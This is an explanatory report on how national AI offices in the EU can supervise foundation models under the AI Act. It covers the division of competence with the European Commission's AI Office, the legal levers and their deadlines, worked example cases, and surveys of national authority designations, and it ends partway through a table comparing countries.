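# How national AI offices in the EU can oversee foundation models: powers, disclosure, testing and staffing

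## Who supervises foundation models in the European Union

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. It covers AI systems, which are the products and services people use, and the large models that many of them run on. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for models, while authorities in the 27 member states enforce most of the rules for systems. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) describes this division as a hybrid arrangement in which the national part still dominates, and reports researchers' concern that enforcement will be uneven across countries.

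### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A foundation model, which the AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model, is trained on broad data and can perform many tasks. The same model can draft a letter, summarise a contract or write computer code, although its developer did not build it specifically for any of them. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the larger models of the French company Mistral.

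The legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, depends on whether a model "displays significant generality". This is hard to measure, so the Commission uses training computation as a rough proxy. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, takes roughly that much computation. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to meet the definition, and one below it may be general enough to qualify.

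The Act regulates models separately from AI systems, the finished products that customers use. For example, a bank that wants a chatbot to answer questions about accounts and cards might buy access to a developer's model, add instructions, its own product information and a chat window, and put the result on its website. Under the Act, the model is a component and the chatbot is an AI system.

The companies also have separate roles. The developer is the provider of the model because it puts the model on the market. The bank is the provider of the chatbot because it offers the chatbot under its own name, and the Act also calls it a downstream provider because it builds on a model. The bank is also the deployer because it uses the chatbot in its work. If the bank had bought a finished chatbot that a software firm sells under its own brand, the software firm would be the downstream provider and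 the bank would be only the deployer.

Outsourcing makes it harder to tell who the provider is. The definition of a provider includes anyone who "has an AI system developed", so a bank that commissions a chatbot from a contractor may be its provider without writing any code. It is uncertain how much control the bank must have had over the work to count as the provider, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a study of the Act's definitions, singles out this phrase as needing careful analysis. A national authority has to settle who the provider is before it knows whose duties to check.

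The bank's obligations depend on what its system does. The European Commission sorts AI systems into four groups in its FAQ. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include specified uses in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement. For some other systems, such as customer chatbots, the only requirement is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The remaining systems face no requirements, and the Commission expected them to make up 85% of all AI systems when it drafted the law. That estimate predates the spread of generative chatbots, so the true share today may well be lower.

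### What model providers must do

Every provider of a foundation model on the EU market has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in the law's current wording. In plain words, the provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and supply it when the authorities ask;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own duties;
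- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have reserved their works against automated copying;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the Commission.

The technical documentation is the most detailed of these records, covering the model's architecture, its data, the computing resources used to train it and its energy consumption. The information for downstream providers is less detailed, but the model provider must supply it without being asked. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

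Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. A model counts as open-source if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it and its parameters are public. Its provider still needs the copyright policy and the public summary of training content, but does not have to give technical documentation to authorities or an information pack to downstream providers. If the bank in the example downloads such a model, the bank and anyone who later inspects it have to work from whatever the developer has published.

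The exception does not cover models with systemic risk. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission has designated it as equivalent to them. The law presumes such capabilities once training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It may contest the classification with evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but evidence of added safety measures is generally not enough, because the Commission judges the model's risk without them.

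Providers of these models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce Union-wide risks, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the Commission and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. A provider can show compliance with all these duties by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice or by other means that the Commission finds adequate.

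The bank is unlikely to take on a model provider's duties by accident, even if it trains the bought-in model further on its own correspondence. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider only if the change is significant. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the bank cannot find out or estimate that figure and the model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, which is more than thirty times the computation that normally makes a model general-purpose. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet this test. For now, the model duties rest almost entirely on the original developers, and very few of the companies that a national authority deals with in its ordinary work will owe them.

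### The bodies involved

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the central body at EU level and supervises foundation models and some AI systems. The AI Board, with one representative from each member state, coordinates how countries apply the AI Act and advises them and the Commission. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. In June 2026, the Commission announced the experts' appointment for two years (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can also alert the Commission to a model that it thinks should be classified as having systemic risk.

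Each member state needs at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are already on the market and can demand documents, order corrections and impose penalties. A notifying authority approves and monitors the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. One of the market surveillance authorities also serves as the country's single point of contact on AI Act matters for the Commission, other member states and the public.

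A national AI office, meaning the body that leads or coordinates this work in a country, can have almost any official title. On the list that accompanies the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, Italy's contact point is its cybersecurity agency, Latvia's is a consumer protection body and Lithuania's is the communications regulator. A country may also have a separate authority check high-risk systems at financial institutions, so the national AI office may have to work through the financial supervisor if a bank moves from a simple chatbot to something more sensitive.

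### When the rules apply

The original timetable changed in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act. These are the dates that matter for supervision:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
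| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the model duties; openness rules for chatbots and deepfakes; enforcement of the bans |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed sensitive areas, such as employment |
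| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The high-risk rules were originally due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union's legislators postponed them, citing missing technical standards and member states' delays in setting up national authorities. The postponement gives the national offices more time to prepare.

The duties on model providers applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn. The Commission still prefers to begin with technical discussions, which it calls the "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI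 Act obligations*. But the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The August 2027 compliance deadline in the table applies to models from before August 2025, which can be hard to identify. The Commission treats every version a provider derives from the same large training run as the same model, whatever its name, so a release that a developer advertises as new in late 2026 may legally count as one of these older models. Telling the two apart can take technical details that the developer has not published. A national office may therefore be unable to tell from public information whether the model behind a bank's chatbot must already meet the duties.

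### What is left for a national office

Article 88 of the Act, as reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 88* page, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the rules on foundation models. A market surveillance authority can only ask the Commission to use those powers, and only where the authority's own work requires it. This leaves open what a national office can do about foundation models and whether it can find the staff to do it.

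Suppose the bank builds a second tool on the same purchased model, this time to sort job applications, and the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The fault may lie in the bank's instructions or in the underlying model. Once the high-risk rules apply, the national authority can examine the tool and order the bank to correct it, but it cannot give orders to the model's developer. It would have to gather enough evidence from the outside to suspect the model, and then persuade the AI Office to act.

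The Omnibus further reduced what national authorities supervise. With some exceptions, the AI Office now supervises systems whose provider also made the model or belongs to the same corporate group as the company that did. It therefore supervises ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, while the national authority still supervises the bank's chatbot. National offices remain responsible for a very large number of products, most of them built by companies that know little about how the model they bought works.

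According to the European Commission's *Article 70* page, each country's authorities must have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, and knowledge of the relevant standards and law. The article does not specify how many. This mix of expertise is hard for a small country to hire, and many countries were slow even to decide who should do the hiring. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, Marcelin found that the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states.

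Much of what a national office might do concerns transparency towards regulators, the public or downstream providers. Developers give regulators technical documentation and incident reports, which the regulators must keep confidential. The AI Act names both national authorities and the AI Office as recipients of the technical documentation, although the Commission's guidance has national authorities ask the AI Office to obtain it for them. The public receives much less information. For a model, it gets mainly a summary of the training content, and for a chatbot built on that model, it may only get a notice that the customer is talking to a machine. Developers also give information privately to downstream providers, such as a bank that offers the chatbot, and an inspector may find it easier to read that information at the bank than to request it from the AI Office.

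A regulator's own transparency is a separate matter. It covers the complaints the regulator receives, its investigations, its decisions and its staff numbers. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office must publish decisions in which it finds that an AI system breaks the rules or in which it accepts binding commitments from a company. Member states have lighter duties under Article 70. They must make public how to contact their authorities, and every two years they must report on the authorities' money and staff to the Commission, which passes the information to the AI Board. The article neither requires nor forbids them to publish that report. A national office could disclose more about its own work, within the limits of confidentiality, without new powers over developers.

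## What the law lets a national office do

A national office can act directly against an AI system, but it needs the European Commission's help to reach the model inside it. Chapter V of the AI Act sets the duties of model providers, and Articles 88 to 94 empower the Commission to enforce them. Articles 74 to 77 cover the supervision of systems. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus rewrote much of Article 75 but barely changed the rules on models. An official handling a complaint first has to work out who supervises the system.

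### Systems that the AI Office supervises

The AI Office has had exclusive competence over two groups of systems since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. National authorities cannot run their own cases against the providers of these systems. The original Act already let the AI Office monitor and supervise some of them, but its wording did not make that power exclusive.

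The first group covers systems that come from the model's own developer or its corporate group, such as ChatGPT. The second covers very large online platforms and search engines that are themselves AI systems, and AI systems integrated into such services. The Commission designates these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Who developed the model doesn't matter in the second group, so if a designated marketplace built a small firm's shopping assistant into its site, the assistant would come under the AI Office.

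The recitals, or opening explanatory paragraphs, of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justify the change by citing the reach of these systems and the Commission's existing powers over models and large platforms. For platforms, the assessment is to start from the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires.

Four kinds of system in the first group stay with national authorities:

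- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- high-risk systems in critical infrastructure;
- systems that law-enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide, so far as Article 74(6) covers them;
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

The exception for police, border authorities and banks contains a wrong cross-reference. It cites Article 74(6), which covers only financial institutions, while police and border systems appear in Article 74(8). Read literally, the exception would not cover the police. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian communications regulator, lists police and border systems among those that national authorities supervise, which fits a broader reading. The legislators probably meant this, since the purpose stated in the recitals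 is to leave areas with specific sectoral supervision to the member states. The Omnibus has another wrong cross-reference in Article 75(2a), which cites paragraph 1a for a duty of assistance that is in paragraph 1b. The error in the exception should seldom matter, because the exception is needed only where the police force or bank, or its corporate group, also developed the model. In such a case, a national office would be wise to agree in writing with the AI Office on which authority is responsible before it acts.

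The AI Office has exclusive competence over the providers of these systems, and over a deployer only if that deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. National authorities still supervise all other deployers. A national authority therefore cannot investigate OpenAI over ChatGPT, but it can check a recruitment agency that uses ChatGPT to sort applicants. Supervising deployers may be the larger part of the work for many offices, because one chatbot can have thousands of business users in a single country.

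The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, and some extra ones. It can inspect premises, make a company's commitments legally binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The fines go into the EU budget, so a national authority that supplies the evidence for a case receives no share of them. Before the AI Office restricts a system or takes it off a market, it must notify the authority responsible for that market.

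### Systems that national authorities supervise

For other systems, the national authority can act on its own. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system on the national market.

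The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states of such a ban. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too. If anyone objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification, or within 60 days for a prohibited practice. One country's decision can lead to restrictions across the Union, so its authority needs a case file it can defend to the other 26 member states.

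The authority has wider rights of access for high-risk systems. The provider must give it full access to the documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, remotely where appropriate. The authority can see source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have been insufficient.

These rights cover only the company under inspection. A software firm that bought its model can hand over its own instructions and test results, but it does not have the developer's training data. The authority can still order the firm's product off the market, which puts some pressure on the developer because it loses a customer. But the local firm bears most of the loss, even if the fault lies in the model.

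Two provisions cover joint work. Article 75(2) applies to general-purpose systems that companies can use directly for a high-risk purpose. An authority that suspects such a system breaks the rules must cooperate with the AI Office on an evaluation and inform the AI Board and other authorities. Article 74(11) lets authorities propose joint investigations, coordinated by the AI Office, of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more countries.

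### What a national office can ask for, and by when

A national office has nine main levers under the Act, and only four of them reach models:

| Lever | Article | Reaches | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a model | 53(1)(a) | Models | None |
| Model information needed to finish a high-risk investigation | 75(3) | Models | 30 days |
| Request that the Commission use its powers over a model | 88(2) | Models | None |
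| Help from the scientific panel | 68, 69 | Models and systems | None |
| Request for action on a system under the AI Office | 75(2a) | Systems | Four months for a reply |
| Joint evaluation of a general-purpose system | 75(2) | Systems | None |
| Investigations for the AI Office, and lent staff | 75a(5), 75a(7) | Systems | None |
| Documents and tests for fundamental-rights bodies | 77 | Systems | "Without undue delay" for documents, "reasonable time" for tests |
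| Order to correct or withdraw a system | 79 | Systems | At most 15 working days for the company |

**Documentation.** Article 53 names national authorities among the recipients of a developer's technical documentation, so an authority could in principle write to the developer and ask for it. Other provisions support this reading, because they require developers to cooperate with national authorities as necessary and require the EU representative of a non-EU developer to keep the documentation at the authorities' disposal for ten years.

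In practice, a national office requests documentation through the AI Office. Developers who follow the Code of Practice fill in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. They release the items for authorities only when the AI Office requests them, either on its own initiative or at a national authority's request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request.

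The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A national office may therefore still write to a developer directly, and a cooperative developer may answer. If the developer refuses, the Commission, not the national office, has the power under Article 91 to demand the documents on pain of a fine. An office should plan on going through the Commission, a route for which the Act sets no deadline.

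Naming the version of the model also helps. In its guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) expects developers to keep the documentation up to date for as long as the model is in use, so the current file may describe a later version than the one a complaint is about. The authority may request only strictly necessary data, and must keep it confidential and delete it once it is no longer needed.

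**Information for a high-risk case.** Article 75(3) gives a firmer right. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, despite "all appropriate efforts" to obtain it, the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant to the system's compliance. It has 30 days to do so. Because the AI Office decides what is relevant, the authority may get less than it hoped for. The provision will also have little use before December 2027, when the first high-risk rules start to apply. Even then, it would not normally cover a bank's customer chatbot that misstates fees. And if the model is open-source and carries no systemic risk, its developer may not have been required to write the documentation, so the AI Office could have little to send.

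**Action against a model.** Under Article 88(2), an authority that asks the Commission to use its powers over a developer must show that the request is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. The article sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the Commission to explain a refusal. An evaluation is harder to obtain than a document request. According to the text in Osborne Clarke, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, and it may evaluate a model only to assess compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate the Union-wide risks of a model with systemic risk.

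**Action on a system under the AI Office.** Under Article 75(2a), added by the Omnibus, an authority that has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a provider or deployer of one of these systems can send the AI Office a reasoned request to assess the matter. The request goes through the single point of contact. Within four months the AI Office must announce that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not, though an investigation may take much longer. If the AI Office goes ahead, it must tell the contact point about major developments, such as the opening of proceedings or a fine, and about the outcome.

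Article 75a(2) contains a looser version, which allows an authority to ask for an assessment when it only has "reason to suspect" non-compliance. It doesn't specify what the request must contain or set a deadline for the answer. It is unclear whether the legislators meant this as a separate route. If so, an office could use it to pass on an early warning based on a few credible complaints, and keep the full request for a case with better evidence.

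Market surveillance authorities can ask the scientific panel to support their work, and Article 69 lets any member state call on the panel's experts for enforcement. The country may have to pay for the help, at the same rate as the Commission. For an office with one or two technical staff, a few days of an expert's time could cost less than a permanent post when the question is narrow, such as whether a fault comes from the model or from the product around it. Article 84 also requires the Commission to designate testing support structures, which give authorities independent technical advice on request.

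The panel can also alert the AI Office to models that pose a concrete risk at Union level, a power no national office has. After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to assess the model once it has informed the AI Board. A country can send the panel's experts evidence but cannot order an alert, because the experts may not take instructions from anyone. A fault that shows up only in one country's products is unlikely to justify an alert.

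A member state can also use its seat on the AI Board, which receives national opinions on alerts and on experience with systems built on foundation models. This is a slow way to influence the supervision of models, but it does not require a legal case. If a local company builds on a faulty model, the office can tell it about Article 89(2), which lets downstream providers complain directly to the AI Office about a developer.

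**Investigations for the AI Office.** The AI Office may ask a national authority to inspect a company or gather facts on its behalf, using the authority's powers under national law. With the authority's agreement, the AI Office may also appoint national experts, auditors or whole investigative teams to help with its own monitoring, and the relevant national authorities must receive the resulting information. Lending someone to a case against a large developer would be good training, though a small office may struggle to spare the person. Both arrangements cover only AI systems. For evaluations of models, Article 92 mentions independent experts but not national officials.

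**Fundamental-rights bodies.** Article 77 gives powers to bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as a national equality body that enforces non-discrimination law. Such a body can obtain any documentation the market surveillance authority holds under the Act, if it needs the documentation for its mandate. If necessary, the authority must get the documents from the provider or deployer. The Omnibus removed wording that had limited this access to certain high-risk systems. If the documents do not show whether somebody has broken the law, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. This right still covers only high-risk systems. The recitals of the EU text confirm that the body keeps any power it has under other laws to question companies directly. An equality body may therefore be able to start investigating a biased recruitment tool before the AI Act's high-risk rules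 apply.

### The country that hosts a provider

A country has additional tasks if the provider of a system that the AI Office supervises, or the provider's legal representative, is based there. A small member state can take on these tasks just because a large American developer has set up a European subsidiary in its capital.

When the AI Office sends a company an information request, it must send a copy to the host country's market surveillance authority, and it must inform that authority before an inspection. It also passes on reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems. Under the official European Union text, if a company obstructs an inspection, the authority in that country must help the inspectors, with the police if necessary. In countries that require a judge's permission to enter business premises, the AI Office applies for it. The judge may check that the planned measures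 are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file.

A host country should settle these matters before the first inspection because they are hard to arrange at short notice, even though they require few people. It needs an official who can receive a confidential notice at any time, an agreement with the police, and a court that knows the limits of its review.

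In return, the host authority learns early which systems the AI Office is looking into. The same is not true of models, because Article 91, which governs information requests to model developers, contains no duty to send the host country a copy. Its authority could receive a copy of the AI Office's questions about a chatbot without being told of a parallel request about the model that runs it.

### Four cases

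**A developer's own chatbot.** A national office receives complaints that a developer's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Because the developer also made the model, the AI Office supervises both, even if the developer is a local company. The national office collects the evidence and sends a request through the contact point, but it first checks who owns the company named in the terms of service. The AI Office is responsible for the chatbot if that company is a subsidiary of the developer, and the national authority is responsible if it is an unrelated firm that buys access to the model. If a company sells the chatbot as part of a medical device, the product exception applies and the national authority supervises that device.

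**A local recruitment tool built on another company's model.** A local software firm buys in a model and builds a recruitment tool on it. The tool has the same bias against women as the bank's tool in the earlier example. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies tools of this kind as high-risk. The national authority supervises the tool, and the AI Office supervises the model.

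Once the high-risk rules apply, the authority can start with the firm's documentation, its test data and the information the developer gave the firm about the model. If these do not explain the ranking, the authority asks the developer for the missing facts. If the developer does not provide them, the authority asks the AI Office for help under Article 75(3).

A case against the developer is harder to make, because a biased model does not by itself break the rules for model providers. For most models, those rules concern documentation, information and copyright. The authority would have to identify a specific breach, such as not giving the software firm the information it needed for a good understanding of the model's limitations. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must also reduce Union-wide risks, but one biased recruitment tool would hardly prove a failure to do so.

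If a bank builds the tool for its own hiring, the case probably stays with the ordinary market surveillance authority, because the financial supervisor's role covers only systems directly connected with financial services. If a very large platform integrates the tool into its service, the AI Office oversees the tool's provider.

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open model for tax law, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. The developer trained the original model with 3 × 10^24 operations, and the fine-tuning takes another 2 × 10^21. Under the Commission's one-third test, the threshold for becoming a model provider is a third of the original figure, or 10^24 operations. The start-up used one five-hundredth of that, so it is the provider of a system built on another developer's model, and the national authority supervises its product.

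The result can change if a company cannot find or estimate how much computation the original developer used. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the company must then compare its own computation with a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22, if the model carries no systemic risk. The start-up is still well below this substitute threshold. A larger project with 5 × 10^22 operations would exceed it, despite reaching only 5% of the real threshold. A start-up in that position has good reason to find out the original developer's figure. A national office can help, because the Act allows it to give small companies guidance and advice.

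If a start-up crosses the threshold, its documentation duties cover only the changes it made to the model and the new training data it used. Its supervisor would probably change too, because the start-up would now be the provider of both the modified model and the product built on it, and Article 75(1) assigns such cases to the AI Office. If the original model carries systemic risk, the start-up would also have to notify the Commission within two weeks. All this rests on the Commission's guidelines, which a court could read differently, so an office should record the figures it relied on.

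A ministry might introduce an AI assistant that drafts replies to letters from the public. If a supplier built the assistant on another company's model, the national authority supervises the supplier as provider and the ministry as deployer. If the ministry built it on a purchased model, the national authority supervises the ministry as both provider and deployer. If the ministry bought the model developer's own assistant, the AI Office supervises the developer, while the national authority still supervises how the ministry uses it. If the AI Office needs access to the ministry's data or system during an investigation, the national authority must assist it.

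These arrangements can put one part of a government in charge of checking another. The Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially, which is easier if the office does not report to the ministry that runs the assistant.

For high-risk systems used in policing, border control, asylum and the courts, Article 74(8) requires the country to appoint its data protection authority, or a body with comparable guarantees of independence, as the supervisor. If a police or asylum authority is the provider, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it. An office that expects such cases has to obtain the clearances in advance.

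### What a good reasoned request contains

The law strongly supports setting up a small team to investigate local products and prepare requests to the AI Office to a common standard. Nearly every national route to a model or a large developer's chatbot requires such a request, and a country can set up the team without new legislation if its authorities already have their basic powers. The law gives much weaker support to a plan that depends on regular access to developers' documentation, because the AI Office controls that access in practice and has a deadline only in high-risk cases.

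Article 75(2a) prescribes a minimum. The request must name the provider or deployer and the authority that sends it. It must also describe the facts, identify the provisions that the company has allegedly infringed, and give the reasons for suspicion, including any harmful effects. A request that met only this minimum would leave the AI Office to do much of the checking again. Suppose that a developer's own chatbot app fails to tell users of a small country's language that they are talking to a machine. A useful request would contain:

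- **The reason the AI Office is responsible**, with evidence that the same company or group made the app and the model;
- **The rule and its starting date**, here the duty to inform users, which has applied since August 2026;
- **A record that somebody else can repeat**, with the dates, app version, language, settings and full conversations, including attempts in which the notice did appear;
- **The effects**, such as the number of complaints and whether children or other vulnerable people use the app;
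- **The steps so far**, with copies of letters to the company and its replies;
- **The action wanted**, and any help that the authority can offer, such as staff who speak the language.

The evidence and the authority's own comments belong in separate documents. A company under investigation has a right to see the AI Office's file. That right does not cover the AI Office's correspondence with national authorities, but the AI Office may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

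A request for information about a model should be narrower. Article 75(3) requires the authority to show that it made all appropriate efforts to get the information, so it should list whom it asked and what they answered. It should then explain how the missing information would help it decide whether the high-risk system complies. In the recruitment case, a request for "all documentation on the model" could easily be narrowed. The authority would do better to ask for the developer's test results on differences between men and women for the model version the tool used to rank the applicants.

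## Surveys of national offices: how they are organised and what they publish

A national authority that wants the AI Office to act on a developer's own chatbot has to send its request through the country's single point of contact. Many countries had not appointed one by the August 2025 deadline, and a year later some still had nobody to supervise AI systems. Counts of the countries that have appointed their authorities range from two to all 27, partly because the counts were made on different dates but mostly because sources differ in what they accept as an appointment.

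### How many countries have appointed their authorities

Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, used official websites, press articles and legal blogs to check the progress of the 27 EU countries a week before the deadline. Thirteen had not publicly announced any authority. Only Denmark and Lithuania had completed the legal steps, and 21 countries had not yet sent a bill to parliament. The other four had a bill under discussion, although Romania's did not deal with the authorities.

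The delays had ordinary political causes. In France, the government reportedly struggled for months to divide the powers between existing bodies. Luxembourg's parliament was still reviewing its bill, and an early election slowed the work in Germany. Pinto had no access to confidential talks between ministries and relied on machine translation for many documents, so the study may have missed some decisions. Some countries could also choose an authority before publishing a bill, as Cyprus did when it became one of the first to notify the Commission of its choice.

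In April 2026, the European Commission's list of contact points still had only the eight entries that Marcelin had counted in March. The Commission marked three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting final national adoption.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a public guide to the AI Act, found more progress in June 2026. Nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Another twelve had a pending bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

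Only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia appear both on the Commission's list and among those nine countries. Denmark, Finland and Hungary had made their appointments by law months earlier, but their entries were still blank in April, as was Malta's. Latvia had a name on the list, although the tracker describes that choice as a suggestion in a ministry report. In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, a map from the Irish research centre ADAPT, Cabas Arráiz (2026) attributes such gaps to delays in updating the Commission's databases after national decisions. A blank entry is therefore weak evidence that a country has no authority.

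Counting national laws gives a lower figure. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) covers 21 member states, only four of which had a national AI law in force in June: Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia. Ten others had bills. Ireland is one of the ten but also belongs to the group of nine, because its government had already appointed authorities by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation. Hungary used a government decree.

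The claim that every country has complied comes from the law firm CMS. Its *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* counts the regulators that already check ordinary products under EU law, in 38 categories that include toys, lifts and medical devices. One of its examples is the Greek recycling agency. These regulators have a role when a product in their field contains AI, but a citizen could not use a list of them to find out who will look into a bank's chatbot or a biased recruitment tool.

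All 27 countries have named the fundamental-rights bodies that can obtain documents under Article 77 of the AI Act. CMS counts 208 of them, from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. These bodies are not the authorities that enforce the Act. Naming them is easier than designating the enforcement authorities, and a country that has done only this does not fully comply.

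| Source | Date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto | 23 July 2025 | Countries that had legally designated their authorities | 2 of 27 |
| European Commission | April 2026 | Contact points on the official list | 8 of 27, 3 of them pending |
| Cullen International | June 2026 | Countries with a national AI law in force | 4 of 21 |
| Future of Life Institute | 17 June 2026 | Countries with both kinds of authority | 9 of 27 |
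| Future of Life Institute | 17 June 2026 | Countries that had named fundamental-rights bodies | 27 of 27 |
| Cabas Arráiz | 1 September 2026 | Individual bodies in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway | 72 |
| CMS | Undated | Existing product regulators | About 2,000, in all 27 |

The figure of nine is the most useful for judging whether a country has met its duty, but it is already out of date. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026 and made the federal network regulator the market surveillance authority, contact point and complaints point (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). That probably brings the total to at least ten. Poland's lower house passed a bill in June, and Greece expected a draft that month.

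Austria had made less progress. In a press release on 30 July (APA-OTS, *Grüne/Zorba*, 2026), the opposition Greens complained that the country still had no authority and no government bill after a year of quarrels over who should be responsible. The Greens have an interest in making the delay sound bad, but their complaint matches the June tracker.

### A named authority may be unable to act

Denmark met the deadline with a law that took effect on 2 August 2025. The law named the Agency for Digital Government as coordinator, and the data protection authority and the court administration as additional supervisors. The tracker therefore lists Denmark's position as clear.

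A year later, when the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes began to apply, Denmark had nobody to enforce them. The country had already designated authorities, but the 2025 law evidently did not cover these rules. According to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a news report from 6 August, the responsible ministry was still working on the appointment. The previous government had introduced a bill to fill the gap, but it lapsed with the March election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council pointed out that, in the meantime, a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

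In Austria, by contrast, the telecoms and broadcasting regulator runs an AI Service Desk that helps people apply the Act, although the regulator has no formal power to enforce the Act. An Austrian company could get advice from the desk, while a Danish company could find that a designated authority did not deal with the question.

The surveys cannot show such differences because they are collections of laws, bills and announcements. Pinto, for example, recorded how many authorities each country had chosen, whether they were new and whether data protection authorities were among them. These records don't show whether anyone at an authority responds to correspondence or can test a product. An authority consisting of one official with other duties would count the same as a fully staffed agency.

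A ministry can check its own arrangements more directly by sending a trial complaint about a chatbot to the published address, timing the reply, and asking which official would prepare a request to the AI Office. If two authorities each pass the complaint to the other, the ministry has found a problem that no list of designations would show. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026), which maps national AI laws and bills since 2021, also argues that enforcement is now a greater test of the single market than national rules are.

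### How countries have divided the work

The Act leaves countries free to choose their own structure, and most have given the work to bodies that already existed. These seven countries show the main variants:

| Country | Lead or contact body | Legal status | Other supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | Designated | None named in the designation |
| Spain | AESIA, a specialised AI agency | Agency founded in 2023; implementing bill pending in June 2026 | Sector authorities |
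| Germany | Federal network regulator | Law in force since 29 July 2026 | Financial, media, product and state authorities |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Law in force since 10 October 2025 | Financial supervisors |
| Ireland | Minister for Enterprise, with a National AI Office due to take over by August 2026 | Statutory instrument of 2025; bill pending in June 2026 | 15 existing bodies |
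| Finland | Transport and Communications Agency | Law in force since 1 January 2026 | Energy, medicines and other authorities |
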